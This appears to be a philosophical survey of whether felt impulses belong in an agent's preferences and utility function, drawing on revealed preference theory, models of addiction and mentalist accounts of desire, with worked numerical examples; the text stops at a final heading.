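# Whether an agent's felt impulses count as its goals: desire and utility in models of rational agents

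## What it would mean to treat an impulse as a goal

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's beliefs and wants bear on its choices, and of how those beliefs and wants ought to fit together. Its central tool is the utility function, which assigns higher numbers to the outcomes an agent prefers. Economists use utility functions to model what people buy and how they bargain, and philosophers use them to work out what a rational person would do, given what that person wants. Both uses presuppose that we have already settled what the agent prefers.

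People sometimes feel an impulse to do something they decided against an hour ago and will regret an hour later. Philosophers, economists and psychologists disagree about whether such an impulse belongs in a person's utility function alongside their plans and considered wishes. They also disagree about whether an agent that only follows its impulses has goals that change from moment to moment or no goals at all.

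### The second episode

In *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, Thoma (2018) describes someone who likes to stream a television show during the afternoon coffee break. When the break starts, they prefer to watch one episode and then go back to work. Once the episode is over, they prefer to watch another. After the second episode, their earlier preference returns, and they wish they had stopped at one.

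The case has three possible outcomes. If the viewer watches no episodes, they finish the work but have a dull break. If they watch one, the break is interesting and they still finish the work. If they watch two, they see more of the show but don't finish the work.

| | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first episode | one episode | no episode | two episodes |
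| After the first episode | two episodes | one episode | no episode |
| After the second episode | one episode | no episode | two episodes |

The viewer has learned nothing in the meantime that would justify the change. A viewer who stayed for a second episode on hearing that the afternoon's deadline had moved would have changed plans for a good reason. The psychiatrist George Ainslie gives the usual definition of impulsiveness in behavioural economics as, roughly, a temporary preference for an option that is poorer by the person's own usual standards, without any new information about its value.

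### Impulse, desire, preference and goal

In everyday speech, the viewer "wants" both to watch the second episode and to get the work done. The word has at least four meanings here.

An impulse is a felt pull towards doing something now, whether or not the agent approves of it. Shaw (2024), in *Urges*, uses "urge" and "impulse" interchangeably, with examples ranging from hunger and itches to the habit of checking one's phone. Shaw identifies four features of urges: they prompt behaviour, they do not come directly from deciding or reasoning, they can persist despite attempts to control them, and people can feel them, typically as a push or an attraction. Because of the second feature, someone watching a series cannot simply choose to feel drawn to the next episode. Shaw also separates the urge from the experience of it and from the exercise of control over it. On this account, the urge is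 activity that has already begun and will end in the action unless something intervenes. The viewer's urge is the start of reaching for the remote, at a stage no onlooker could see.

Desire is the wider term. It covers any state of wanting something, including impulses, long-standing wants and wants that the agent has thought through. Philosophers disagree about what makes a state of mind a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) sets out theories that identify desire with a disposition to act, a disposition to feel pleasure, something's seeming good, a pattern of attention or a kind of learning. The entry also distinguishes occurrent desires, which are active in a person's mind at the moment, from standing desires, which are not. An impulse is occurrent by nature. The desire to get the afternoon's work done may well be standing, since the viewer can still have it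 while it lies idle through most of an episode.

A preference ranks one option above another. Someone can desire two incompatible things at once without confusion, but cannot prefer each to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, and separates partial preferences, which concern one aspect of the options, from total preferences, which take everything into account. The viewer's total preference reverses during the break, though as far as entertainment goes, they may prefer two episodes to one throughout the day.

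Feeling an impulse is therefore different from reversing a preference. A viewer might feel a strong pull towards the second episode, still prefer to watch only one, and close the laptop. In Thoma's example, the preference itself reverses. How different the two events are depends on whether a preference is a fact about the mind or about choice, and authors disagree about that.

A goal is an outcome that an agent keeps pursuing as circumstances change and uses to choose its means. If the viewer's goal is to finish the work, it shows in small arrangements such as picking a show with short episodes, turning off autoplay and starting the break early. If the internet connection fails and the work has to move to paper, the viewer still aims to finish it. The impulse to watch a second episode, by contrast, may last only as long as the closing credits.

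Goals can also persist with hardly any impulse to pursue them. *Urges vs. Goals*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes a student called Joe who prides himself on his drive to make something of himself. When he studies, he looks out of the window and doodles. He never gets round to reading a link someone sends him about which college majors lead to the highest earnings. It would be premature to conclude from this that Joe does not care about his future, but we should not ignore how little of his behaviour the supposed goal explains.

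As Thoma points out, standard rational choice theory includes preferences but not ends or desires. An impulse can therefore enter the model only through the agent's preference ranking.

### From a ranking to a scale

A ranking is enough to define the simplest kind of utility function, called "ordinal". Before the break, the viewer ranks one episode above none and none above two. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 can represent this ranking, and so can 500, 2 and 1, because only the order matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), an ordinal function exists for a finite set of options if and only if the agent can compare every pair of options and the comparisons never run in a circle.

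Ordinal numbers aren't enough to compare gambles, because they only rank outcomes and the spacing between them has no meaning. Suppose one even gamble is between outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another is between outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, which favours the first gamble. Relabelling the 5 as 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order, but it raises the second average to 5, which favours the second gamble.

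Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, fixed the spacing by means of the gambles themselves. The procedure works as follows for the viewer before the break, with figures that are purely illustrative. Give the best outcome, one episode, the number 1, and the worst, two episodes, the number 0. No episode lies somewhere in between. To find out where, offer the viewer a choice between a break with no television for certain and a gamble that yields the one-episode outcome with some probability and the two-episode outcome otherwise. At a 50% chance of the good result the viewer turns the gamble down. At 90% the viewer takes it. Suppose that at 70% the viewer does not mind which. Then no episode gets the number 0.7, which is also the gamble's expected utility, the average of its results weighted by their probabilities:

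0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

The choice of 0 and 1 as end points is a convention, like marking the freezing point of water as 0 on a thermometer. If the worst outcome were given 1 and the best 5, the middle one would get 3.8, which is still seven tenths of the way up. Any two scales built this way from the same preferences differ only in their starting point and unit size.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that the method works for every gamble over the outcomes if and only if the agent's preferences meet four conditions:

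- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C.
- Continuity: when B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, it stays so when the agent faces each of them with the same probability, and otherwise gets the same third thing.

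These are conditions on rational preference, and real people do not always meet them. The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known counterexample to independence in 1953. Many people would rather have $2,400 for certain than a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people would rather have a 33% chance of $2,500 than a 34% chance of $2,400. The second choice is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from both options, so independence requires the same preference in both choices. No utility function of this kind fits someone whose preference switches.

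The viewer, by contrast, need not violate any of the four conditions. At each moment the viewer's ranking is complete and free of circles, and it can meet the other two conditions as well. The theorem doesn't restrict where a ranking comes from, so a ranking produced entirely by an impulse can meet the conditions as easily as one produced by a week of reflection.

### What the numbers do not mean

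The word "utility" is easy to misread because it used to mean something else. Jeremy Bentham, quoted in Broome's *Utility* (1991), used it for a thing's tendency to produce benefit, pleasure or happiness. Nineteenth-century economists largely agreed that people pursue pleasure, and they explained preferences by the amount of pleasure each option offered. Around 1900 Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure those amounts accurately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences describes how the order of explanation then reversed, with preference becoming the basic notion and utility a numerical summary of it. The viewer's 0.7 is therefore part of a summary of the viewer's preferences, and does not mean seven tenths of the enjoyment of watching an episode.

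Utility also doesn't measure how good an outcome is for the viewer. In *Lessons from economics*, Broome complains that economists use "utility" both for a person's wellbeing and for the value of a function that represents preferences, and then slip from one meaning to the other. In Broome's example, the goodness of a person's day is the number of hours spent fiddling with a phone. One hour for certain might still be better for that person than an even gamble between two hours and none, because risk can itself be bad. The second hour would then add less utility than the first, even though it adds just as much wellbeing.

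Broome also cites a 1951 argument by Kenneth Arrow. If we square every number on the scale, the viewer's 0.7 becomes 0.49, while 0 and 1 do not change. The viewer behaves as before, but this behaviour now counts as maximising the expected square root of the new numbers. The original scale is more convenient, but Arrow saw nothing in the theorem that gave it special ethical significance. The scale does not measure moral worth either, since a cruel person's preferences can satisfy the four conditions.

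Whether the spacing measures intensity is more contested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory interprets it as the relative strength of an agent's preferences. Broome would allow that only in a special sense, tied to decisions under risk, since a person's answers about gambles also reflect their attitude to risk. On either reading, 0.7 describes which gambles the viewer would accept, not how strongly the viewer feels drawn to any option.

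### One viewer, two functions

We can repeat the procedure just after the first episode ends. Two episodes is the best outcome and gets 1, and no episode is the worst and gets 0. The viewer can no longer choose to watch no episode, but can still say how that outcome compares with the others. If the viewer is indifferent between stopping at one episode and a gamble with a 60% chance of two episodes and a 40% chance of none, then one episode gets 0.6.

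| Illustrative utilities | No episode | One episode | Two episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first episode | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| After the first episode | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

Changing the starting point or unit cannot turn the upper row into the lower one, because the order is different. The same person, measured twice within an hour by the same method, has two utility functions.

One way to compromise is to add the rows together, which gives 0.7 for no episode, 1.6 for one and 1 for two, so one episode wins. But this result depends on arbitrary units. If we multiply the lower row by ten, which the theorem allows, the sums become 0.7, 7 and 10, so two episodes wins. A fair sum would require knowing how much a unit of the tempted viewer's utility is worth in units of the earlier viewer's, and we can't learn that from the gambles. Decision theorists face the same problem when comparing different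 people, because two people can give identical answers about every gamble even if one would be delighted with the best outcome and the other would find it barely tolerable. Without some further assumption, we can't compare one person's utilities before and during temptation either.

Describing the outcomes in more detail does not help either. If we replace "two episodes" with "two episodes, the second under a strong pull to keep watching", the viewer at the start of the break still ranks that outcome last, knowing what the pull will be like.

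### Three questions and four answers

In the viewer's case, whether the impulse belongs in the utility function depends on what the lower row represents. It may be what the viewer prefers at that moment. Or the viewer may still have the preferences in the upper row, but the impulse makes the viewer misjudge or misreport them. Thoma takes the second possibility seriously, but does not assume that the calmer ranking is always the true one. If a woman resolves to give birth without an epidural and then asks for one during labour, her request may express what she cares about better than her resolution did.

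People are happy to have many of their impulses, so whether an impulse counts when the agent disowns it is a separate question. *On the Rational Impotence of Urges* discusses an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which a loving father has a sudden, unmotivated impulse to kill his son. Intuitively, that impulse gives him no reason to act on it, not even a weak one that his love outweighs. Someone could accept this and still think that the viewer's urge to watch a second episode, which the viewer regrets but hardly finds alien, deserves some weight.

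Whether an agent that follows its impulses keeps any goal depends on how long its rankings last. Each row of the table is coherent on its own, but an agent could act on a coherent ranking at every moment of its life and still pursue no goal for longer than a few minutes.

The literature contains four answers. One is that choice shows what an agent prefers, so if the viewer presses play, the viewer preferred the second episode, and the utility function should include that preference (economists call this revealed preference). Another is that an impulse counts for as much as the agent wants its object at the time. A third is that the second episode is a goal only if the viewer, on reflection, approves of wanting it and of acting on the want. The last is that there may be no goal to find, because an agent run by its impulses has no preferences steady enough for a utility function to describe.

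## The view that an agent's choices settle what it wants

For many economists, pressing play on the second episode settles what the viewer preferred. On what philosophers call the behavioural interpretation, to prefer one option to another is to choose it when both are on offer, or to be disposed to. Talk of preferences and utilities then describes patterns of choice, not anything in the chooser's mind. An impulse therefore counts towards what the agent wants when the agent acts on it, but not when the agent resists it. A viewer who feels a strong pull to keep watching but closes the laptop has made the same choice as one who feels no pull.

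### Why leave the causes out

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended an uncompromising version of this view in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). Schipper (2009), in *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?*, quotes their claim that in standard economics "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonymous. Their main argument concerns evidence. Suppose a psychologist concludes from interviews or brain scans that a craving drives people to watch second episodes. If this implies something new about their choices, for example that hiding the "next episode" button would send most of them back to work, we can test it by watching what they choose. If it implies nothing new about choices, Gul and Pesendorfer regard it as vacuous. They accept that interviews and scans can inspire a theory, but consider them irrelevant once we know what the theory predicts.

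The slides for the talk *the idea of neuroeconomics* apply this reasoning to risk aversion. Some researchers attribute much risk-averse behaviour to fear, which they trace largely to a brain structure, the amygdala. Economists call people risk averse when their utility function for wealth is concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. The economists' models make no assumptions about the brain, so discoveries about the amygdala cannot refute them. Gul and Pesendorfer add that no physiological examination could identify how risk averse someone is (quoted on the economics blog Noahpinion, 2015).

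In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Thoma (2021) reaches a similar conclusion without dismissing psychology. People choose out of habit, brute impulse, a sense of obligation or careful calculation, and psychologists disagree about how these work. A theory of consistent choice applies to any agent whose choices are consistent, rather than only to agents that undergo one particular mental process. Researchers have applied it fruitfully to rats, pigeons and non-human primates.

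Three people might each watch a second episode every afternoon. One does it from habit, one has a craving, and one reviews television for a living and has worked out that it pays. If all three would stop once an episode cost more than two dollars, we can predict what they will do with the same utility function, without knowing who has which motive.

Critics object that preferences of this kind cannot explain anything. If preferring the second episode just means choosing it, then "the viewer chose it because they preferred it" is empty. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that an explanation can unify many facts instead of naming a cause. The economist Ian Little made a similar point in 1949, in a passage that Thoma quotes. He wrote that a map of England explains the terrain, although the mapmaker drew it from the terrain alone. In the same way,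 a utility function can show how one afternoon's choice fits with a hundred others, though it doesn't identify what caused that choice.

### From Samuelson to Afriat

The mathematics behind this view began with Paul Samuelson in 1938. Economists at the time widely considered utility unmeasurable, and Beck (2024) recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that Samuelson wanted to remove it from economics altogether. He planned to derive the laws of consumer demand from restrictions on people's observable purchases.

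The basic restriction is the weak axiom of revealed preference. When a buyer takes bundle A although bundle B costs no more, economists call A "revealed preferred" to B, and "strictly" so if B costs less. The axiom rules out any pair of purchases in which A is revealed preferred to B and B is strictly revealed preferred to A. The following buyer breaks it:

| | Cost of 1 coffee and 2 biscuits | Cost of 2 coffees and 1 biscuit | What the buyer takes |
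|---|---|---|---|
| Monday (coffee $1, biscuit $2) | $5 | $4 | 1 coffee and 2 biscuits |
| Tuesday (coffee $2, biscuit $1) | $4 | $5 | 2 coffees and 1 biscuit |

On Monday a buyer spends $5 on one bundle of goods when a second bundle costs $4. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the buyer spends $5 on the second bundle. If the buyer always has some use for an extra dollar, Monday's purchase implies that the first bundle has more utility than the second, and Tuesday's implies that it has less, so no single utility function can fit both purchases. The assumption about the extra dollar is needed because someone indifferent between all bundles could buy any of them without contradiction.

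Samuelson compared purchases only in pairs, so he could not recover everything that utility theory implied about demand. A consumer can choose A over B, B over C and C over A without any two of those choices contradicting each other. Hendrik Houthakker recovered the rest in 1950 by ruling out these longer loops as well.

In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases. Echenique (2019), in *New Developments in Revealed Preference Theory*, gives the modern statement of the theorem. If the list contains no loop of this kind, we can assign to each purchase *k* a number *V*ₖ and a positive number λₖ such that, for every pair of purchases *j* and *k*:

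*V*ⱼ ≤ *V*ₖ + λₖ × (cost of bundle *j* at *k*'s prices − cost of bundle *k* at *k*'s prices)

We can think of *V*ₖ as the utility of the bundle and λₖ as the value of an extra dollar at the time. For the buyer in the table, the bracket equals −1 on both days. Since λₖ is positive, each day's bundle must have higher utility than the other's, which is impossible.

Now suppose the buyer had made the two purchases the other way round, taking two coffees and one biscuit on Monday and one coffee and two biscuits on Tuesday. Each purchase costs $4, and each time the other bundle would have cost $5. The bracket is now +1 on both days, so we can set both *V*s to 0 and both λs to 1. For *c* coffees and *b* biscuits, Afriat's method then gives this utility function:

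*U*(*c*, *b*) = the smaller of (*c* + 2*b* − 4) and (2*c* + *b* − 4)

On Monday, no bundle that costs $4 or less makes the first expression greater than 0. The bundle the buyer takes has a utility of exactly 0, so nothing affordable is better. The same reasoning applies to the second expression on Tuesday.

The theorem guarantees a function in which more is always better and extra units never become more valuable as they accumulate, but other functions may fit too. Multiplying the number of coffees by the number of biscuits would account for these two purchases just as well. The calculation doesn't use the buyer's reasons, so purchases made on impulse pass the test as long as they form no loop.

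Someone can also fail the test and still have aims. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, describe a traveller who first rules out any resort for which another has more stars and a lower price, and then applies a more complicated rule to the rest. Adding a resort that the traveller won't book can change which one they do book, because it may rule out the resort they would otherwise have chosen. No single ranking fits these choices, but an observer who knows the general form of the procedure can work out both steps from the choices.

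### Fitting a craving into a stable utility function

At the start of the break, the viewer would choose one episode over two, but after the first episode the viewer chooses two over one. Described this way, the choices contradict each other. Economists usually deal with this by describing the options in more detail. Thoma points out that a shopper's choices between apples and oranges can look inconsistent when the seasons change, so the description has to include the time of year. For the viewer, it has to include the fact that they have just watched an episode.

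Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy used a similar idea in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988). In their model an addict's tastes stay the same throughout, but past consumption affects how much the addict gets out of consuming now. Past consumption builds up a stock *S*, which fades over time. In a simplified version with separate periods, where *c* is consumption and *d* is the share of the stock that fades each period:

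*S*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *d*)*S*ₜ + *c*ₜ

Utility in each period, *u*ₜ, depends on *c*ₜ, *S*ₜ and spending on everything else. The addict chooses a whole course of consumption to maximise the sum below, where δ is a number below 1 that gives later periods less weight:

*u*₀ + δ*u*₁ + δ²*u*₂ + …

In a harmful addiction, a larger stock of past consumption lowers utility (∂*u*/∂*S* < 0), as when years of smoking damage someone's health. It also makes the next cigarette more valuable (∂²*u*/∂*c*∂*S* > 0). This second effect is the craving, and it is part of the utility function like any other taste.

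The model predicts that addicts respond to prices they have not yet paid. Suppose a cigarette is worth 3 to someone who did not smoke the day before and 8 to someone who did, and that having smoked costs the person 4 the next day in discomfort and poorer health. A cigarette costs 2 today, in the same units. If we look only at today and tomorrow and ignore discounting, the possible plans come out as follows:

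| Plan | Total if tomorrow's price is 2 | Total if tomorrow's price is 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke on neither day | 0 | 0 |
| Smoke today only | −3 | −3 |
| Smoke tomorrow only | 1 | −3 |
| Smoke on both days | 3 | −1 |

At the lower price, the best plan is to smoke on both days. If the smoker learns that tomorrow's price will be 6, the best plan is not to smoke at all, even though today's price hasn't changed. Someone who followed only their immediate impulse would still smoke today, because a cigarette worth 3 costs 2.

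Jonathan Gruber and Botond Köszegi tested this prediction in *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (2001), using cigarette tax increases that American states had enacted but that were not yet in effect. Smokers cut down before the taxes rose. This is good evidence that smokers look ahead, and it counts against treating addiction as a series of impulses with no regard for the future.

But Gruber and Köszegi also showed that a model of failing self-control makes the same prediction. Their smoker maximises a slightly different sum:

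*u*₀ + β(δ*u*₁ + δ²*u*₂ + …)

The extra factor β, which is less than 1, reduces the weight of everything after the present. Each day the reduction applies from that day onward, so the smoker can plan to stop tomorrow and then change the plan when tomorrow comes.

Suppose β is 0.6 in the example, again with no other discounting. At a future price of 6, smoking today brings 1 today and −2 tomorrow, when the smoker will smoke again. The total is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so this smoker also abstains. At a future price of 5.5, tomorrow's loss is only 1.5. Becker and Murphy's smoker still abstains, because 1 − 1.5 is negative, but the smoker with weak self-control smokes, because 1 − 0.9 is positive. The day before, when both days still lay in the future, that smoker would have preferred to abstain.

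Both smokers cut down when they expect higher prices. They stop at different prices, but an observer can't use this to tell them apart without already knowing how much they enjoy smoking. The difference still matters for policy, because in Becker and Murphy's model smokers have already taken the harm to themselves into account, so a tax needs to cover only the harm to other people. Gruber and Köszegi estimated that the best tax would be at least a dollar a pack higher if smokers have the self-control problem.

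Moscati (2021), in *On the recent philosophy of decision theory*, accepts Thoma's account of what economists gain by ignoring the mental causes of choice, but objects that Thoma does not discuss what they lose. The cigarette tax case illustrates one such loss. A defender of the behavioural view could answer that other choices might distinguish the two models, since only the smoker with weak self-control has a reason to pay someone to lock the cigarettes away.

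Becker and Murphy's model of rational addiction can account for the viewer's craving, but not the change of mind. A viewer who fit the model would foresee the effect of the first episode and either plan to watch two from the start or not begin. The viewer on the coffee break plans to stop at one and then watches two.

### The consistent minimiser

Rubinstein and Salant imagine someone who has a clear idea of what they desire and whose happiness we could measure directly. This person always acts in a way that minimizes their measured happiness, perhaps because of a mental problem, a fault in how they make decisions, or a rule of thumb unrelated to their desires.

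Suppose such a person would get a happiness of 3 from watching one episode, 2 from none and 1 from two. Given all three options, they watch two. Given a choice between one and none, they watch none. If we put a minus sign in front of each number, the person always picks the highest number available, so they count as maximising a utility function. Observing them for longer would not reveal a problem, because their choices never conflict.

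Rubinstein and Salant also give a more ordinary example. Someone receives the files of two job candidates in alphabetical order and picks candidate A. An observer would conclude that this person thinks A is the better candidate, but the person ignored the contents of the files and took the one on top.

Gul and Pesendorfer can correctly reply that their theory still predicts what the minimiser will do. But they also define welfare by choice, so if someone would choose one option over another, the chosen option is better for them. On that definition the minimiser is doing as well as possible. Schipper draws out another consequence. Suppose a closed box selects one option over another, and we conclude that this was better for whatever is inside. If we then learned that the box contains a machine, most economists would withdraw the conclusion, although the choice is the same. Observing more choices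 couldn't have shown us that it was a machine, because an engineer could build one that reproduces any finite set of a person's choices.

The economists Bernheim and Rangel propose a more cautious way to judge welfare from choices. They count one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. By this standard, neither one episode nor two counts as better for the viewer, who chooses each at different times. That seems a reasonable way to treat someone whose preferences reverse. It doesn't help with the minimiser, who never hesitates, because whatever the minimiser chooses counts as better.

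A behaviourist could also ask how we would ever discover that someone was a minimiser. If they begged a friend to choose for them, that choice would itself break the pattern. This is a fair point about anyone we are likely to meet. But Rubinstein and Salant's example includes a direct measure of happiness, and if we had one, it would be strange to ignore it just because it was not a choice.

Thoma can avoid this problem more easily by treating "preference" as a technical term in decision theory that need not match what a person desires. The minimiser's preferences can then be the opposite of their desires without contradiction. But on this account, choices settle only what goes into the utility function, not what the person wants. Calling a tempted viewer's second episode "preferred" therefore leaves open whether watching it was one of the viewer's goals.

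An agent can prefer one outcome to another without ever being able to choose between them. Suppose two friends must each pick one of two cafés without talking to each other. Both would most like to meet at the first, but would rather meet at the second than miss each other. As Rubinstein and Salant observe of games like this, neither friend can choose between meeting at the first café and meeting at the second, because the outcome also depends on where the other friend goes. A behaviourist can say what each friend would choose if offered that choice, but nobody ever observes them making it.

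### What the chooser believes

Choices also depend on beliefs. Beck discusses a case from Thoma in which Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado. If we conclude that Sam prefers wasabi, we will probably be wrong about what Sam does next. Sam's choice shows a preference only once we know what Sam thought was on the spoon. Critics therefore argue that preferences cannot simply be choices.

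*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma 2020) accepts that economists must take beliefs into account, but only when describing the options. According to Beck, Thoma requires these descriptions to agree with the agent's beliefs about the options, as long as those beliefs are consistent with each other. The descriptions must also include any feature that would change the agent's choice if the agent believed it was there. On this account, Sam chose "a spoonful of avocado", and we can still identify Sam's preference with that choice.

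Beck objects that the second condition reintroduces motives under another name. Whether a feature changes Sam's choice depends on whether Sam cares about it, which is a fact about what moves Sam to act.

Beck's objection is only partly convincing. We can learn that a "wasabi" label changes what Sam picks without knowing whether Sam hates the taste or has an allergy, so to that extent Thoma can leave Sam's motives unexamined. But we still need to know Sam's beliefs, and a single choice doesn't reveal them. Someone who wants wasabi and recognises it will pick up the same spoon as someone who wants avocado and mistakes the wasabi for it.

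The same problem arises when we try to identify an impulse. By Ainslie's definition, a person acts impulsively only if their preference changes without new information. A viewer who wrongly thinks the deadline has moved may press play at the same moment as one who gives in to a craving. To tell which of them acted impulsively, we need to know what each believed about the deadline.

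## The view that utility measures strength of desire

Whether pressing play was impulsive depends on what the viewer believed, and it may also depend on what the viewer wanted. Mentalists think that preference and utility in decision theory refer to real states of mind that cause and explain choices. If utility measures how strongly an agent desires each outcome, then an impulse is one desire among several, and it counts according to its strength, whether or not the agent approves of it.

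### From common sense to utility

We normally explain why someone drinks from a mug by saying that they wanted coffee and believed there was coffee in the mug. The desire and the belief together cause the action, and they are also the person's reasons for it. In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis called decision theory "the very core of our common-sense theory of persons", put into systematic form. Thoma quotes him and reports that nearly all decision theorists and philosophers of social science agree. Decision theory replaces belief with probability and desire with utility, so we can predict what someone will do when their desires conflict and they are unsure what will happen.

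Lewis was writing about radical interpretation, the task of working out what someone believes, desires and means from the physical facts about them. In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson dispute the argument that an interpreter could do this. But someone who doubts that it is possible can still agree with Lewis that decision theory refines everyday explanation.

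Suppose the viewer has finished one episode and thinks there is a 90% chance of finishing the work if they stop now and a 40% chance if they watch a second. Their desire to finish the work has a strength of 10, and their desire to watch the second episode, based on their ordinary liking for the show, has a strength of 3. An impulse to keep watching adds to that 3. These figures are illustrative and assume that strengths of desire add up.

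| | Stop now | Watch on |
|---|---|---|
| No impulse | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.4 × 10 + 3 = 7 |
| Impulse of strength 1 | 9 | 8 |
| Impulse of strength 3 | 9 | 10 |

The viewer gives in only to the stronger impulse, but the weaker one also raises the utility of watching. If the work mattered less, with a strength of 7 instead of 10, a viewer with the weak impulse would keep watching (6.8 for watching against 6.3 for stopping), while a viewer with no impulse would still stop (5.8 against 6.3). So two people who both close the laptop today can differ in what they want, and they may act differently on another afternoon.

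Someone can be a mentalist about preference without believing that desires have numerical strengths. Thoma distinguishes "constructivists", who regard utility as a convenient way to represent a ranking, from "realists", who think it measures the strength of a desire. A constructivist can still say that the ranking exists in the viewer's mind, but not that the craving had a strength of 3.

We could not add the viewer's utilities before and during temptation, because gambles don't give the two scales a common unit. One clear attraction of realism is that if strength of desire is a real quantity, there is a fact about whether the craving was stronger than the earlier wish to get the work done, even if we can't use gambles to find out.

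### Taking everything into account

Daniel Hausman is a mentalist about preferences but does not equate them with desires. Economists assume that preferences determine choices, given the agent's beliefs and available options. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2023), Hausman infers from this that a preference must already include everything else that bears on the choice. If Jill's preference ranking left out her moral commitments and she then acted on them, the ranking would not have determined her choice.

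Hausman therefore defines a preference as a total subjective comparative evaluation. It ranks the options as the agent understands them and takes everything into account. Jill's ranking of options by how much she would enjoy them is only partial.

The impulse to watch a second episode is partial too, so it is a desire, not a preference. The viewer prefers two episodes only if the impulse changes their overall ranking. Hausman allows that this ranking may rest on "mere whim" and that the agent may abandon it after thinking harder.

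A viewer might also press play while still ranking "stop now" first. Hausman explains "total" in two ways, which give different answers about this viewer. On the first, everything that influences a choice, apart from beliefs and constraints, does so by influencing preferences. The impulse influenced the choice, so the viewer must have preferred to watch. On the second, a total evaluation depends on all the considerations the agent finds relevant. This viewer doesn't regard the pull of the show as a point in favour of watching, just as the man in Warren Quinn's example sees no good in the radios he feels driven to turn on. The impulse then stays out of the ranking, and the viewer acts against their own preference.

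Hausman's 2012 book supports the second answer. Moscati quotes its description of preferences as "more like judgments" than desires are. On that reading, Hausman's account excludes any impulse that makes the viewer act without changing the viewer's judgment. The case is then an exception to the rule that preferences determine choices, which Hausman already regards as an idealisation.

The philosopher Erik Angner objects that Hausman's book makes preference the product of an enormous intellectual effort, which economists neither describe nor need. Moscati agrees, and thinks that economists in practice treat preferences more like simple desires, in the tradition of David Hume. Hausman replies that nobody could complete such an effort, and that economists don't have to explain how a ranking arises. When he calls a preference an "evaluation", he means only that it is a ranking that influences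 choice.

This reply makes the account easier to believe, but it weakens the contrast between a judgement and an impulse. If a ranking can come from anywhere, the viewer's craving can produce one in a second. The account can still exclude impulses that bypass the ranking, but we would need a way to tell that the ranking hadn't changed.

### Whatever moves the agent

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, identify mental states by what they do for an agent. Beliefs represent the world, and preferences motivate action. Philosophers call this approach functionalism. Dietrich and List argue that preferences are real on the same grounds a physicist might give for electrons. Scientists normally accept that whatever their best theories refer to exists, unless they have independent reasons to doubt those theories. The best theories of economic decisions refer to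 something that plays the role of preference, so economists should accept that preferences exist.

They also argue that a theory can be about more than the evidence for it. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, an economist who observes only choices can still have a theory about what the chooser wants.

Several such theories often fit the same choices. Dietrich and List discuss Amartya Sen's example of a dinner guest who would take the larger apple at home. Offered a large, a medium and a small apple, the guest takes the medium one. Offered only the medium and small apples, the guest takes the small one. No single ranking of the apples fits both choices. The guest may care about being polite, want the host's approval, or have a more complicated preference about apples in company. Dietrich and List think that one of these explanations can be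 correct even if they all predict the same choices, and that we could try to find out which by asking the guest or observing the guest in new situations.

On Dietrich and List's account, an impulse easily counts as a desire. If the best theory of the viewer's choices includes a term for a craving that motivates watching, then the craving is real, whatever the viewer thinks of it. They consider only what a desire does, not how it feels, so an impulse that feels strong but hardly affects the viewer's behaviour would count as weak.

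Moscati objects that this merely stipulates that mental states are real, and that researchers disagree about which theory is best. Some psychologists explain choices by simple rules that do not involve preferences. The viewer might be following the rule "keep watching until something interrupts". If that theory predicts how the viewer spends afternoons as well as a theory that includes a craving, Dietrich and List's argument gives us no way to choose between them.

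Guala (2019), in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, argues that a preference is a disposition that depends on beliefs. Saying that salt is soluble means that something about salt makes it dissolve in water, and we can know this without knowing any chemistry. Likewise, saying that an agent prefers an option means that something about the agent leads it to choose that option in certain circumstances, given its beliefs.

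That "something" can vary even within one person. In Guala's example, Tony once felt sick after eating pepperoni pizza and has since refused it three times. The first time, he followed a gut feeling. The second time, he had no such feeling, but he remembered the food poisoning and decided against it. The third time, he refused out of habit. Guala attributes the same preference to Tony in all three cases, so an impulse is as good a basis for a preference as deliberation.

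A preference need not have a psychological cause either. Hermit crabs that receive electric shocks are more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one, and Guala counts this as a preference. A hiring committee can prefer Smith to Jones, Jones to Brown and Brown to Smith because its rules require a majority vote on each pair. A car buyer's preferences can form the same kind of cycle if he always picks the car that is better on two out of three features. Presenting the options differently might remove the buyer's cycle, but the committee would have to change its rules. Guala therefore rejects the mentalist label, although he accepts that most human preferences have psychological causes. Hausman concedes the point and limits his account to human beings.

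On Guala's account, preferences explain how behaviour changes when incentives change. A drug habit that continued at any price would therefore fall outside the theory of choice, though Guala notes that even addicts rarely ignore price completely. The viewer discussed earlier presses play while still ranking "stop now" first. If a charge of two dollars would have stopped them, Guala's account implies that they preferred to watch. Dietrich and List could agree, because the impulse motivated the viewer. On the stricter reading of Hausman, the viewer preferred to stop. If no charge would have made any difference, the impulse would not be a preference on Guala's account either.

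### Coffee on an ordinary morning

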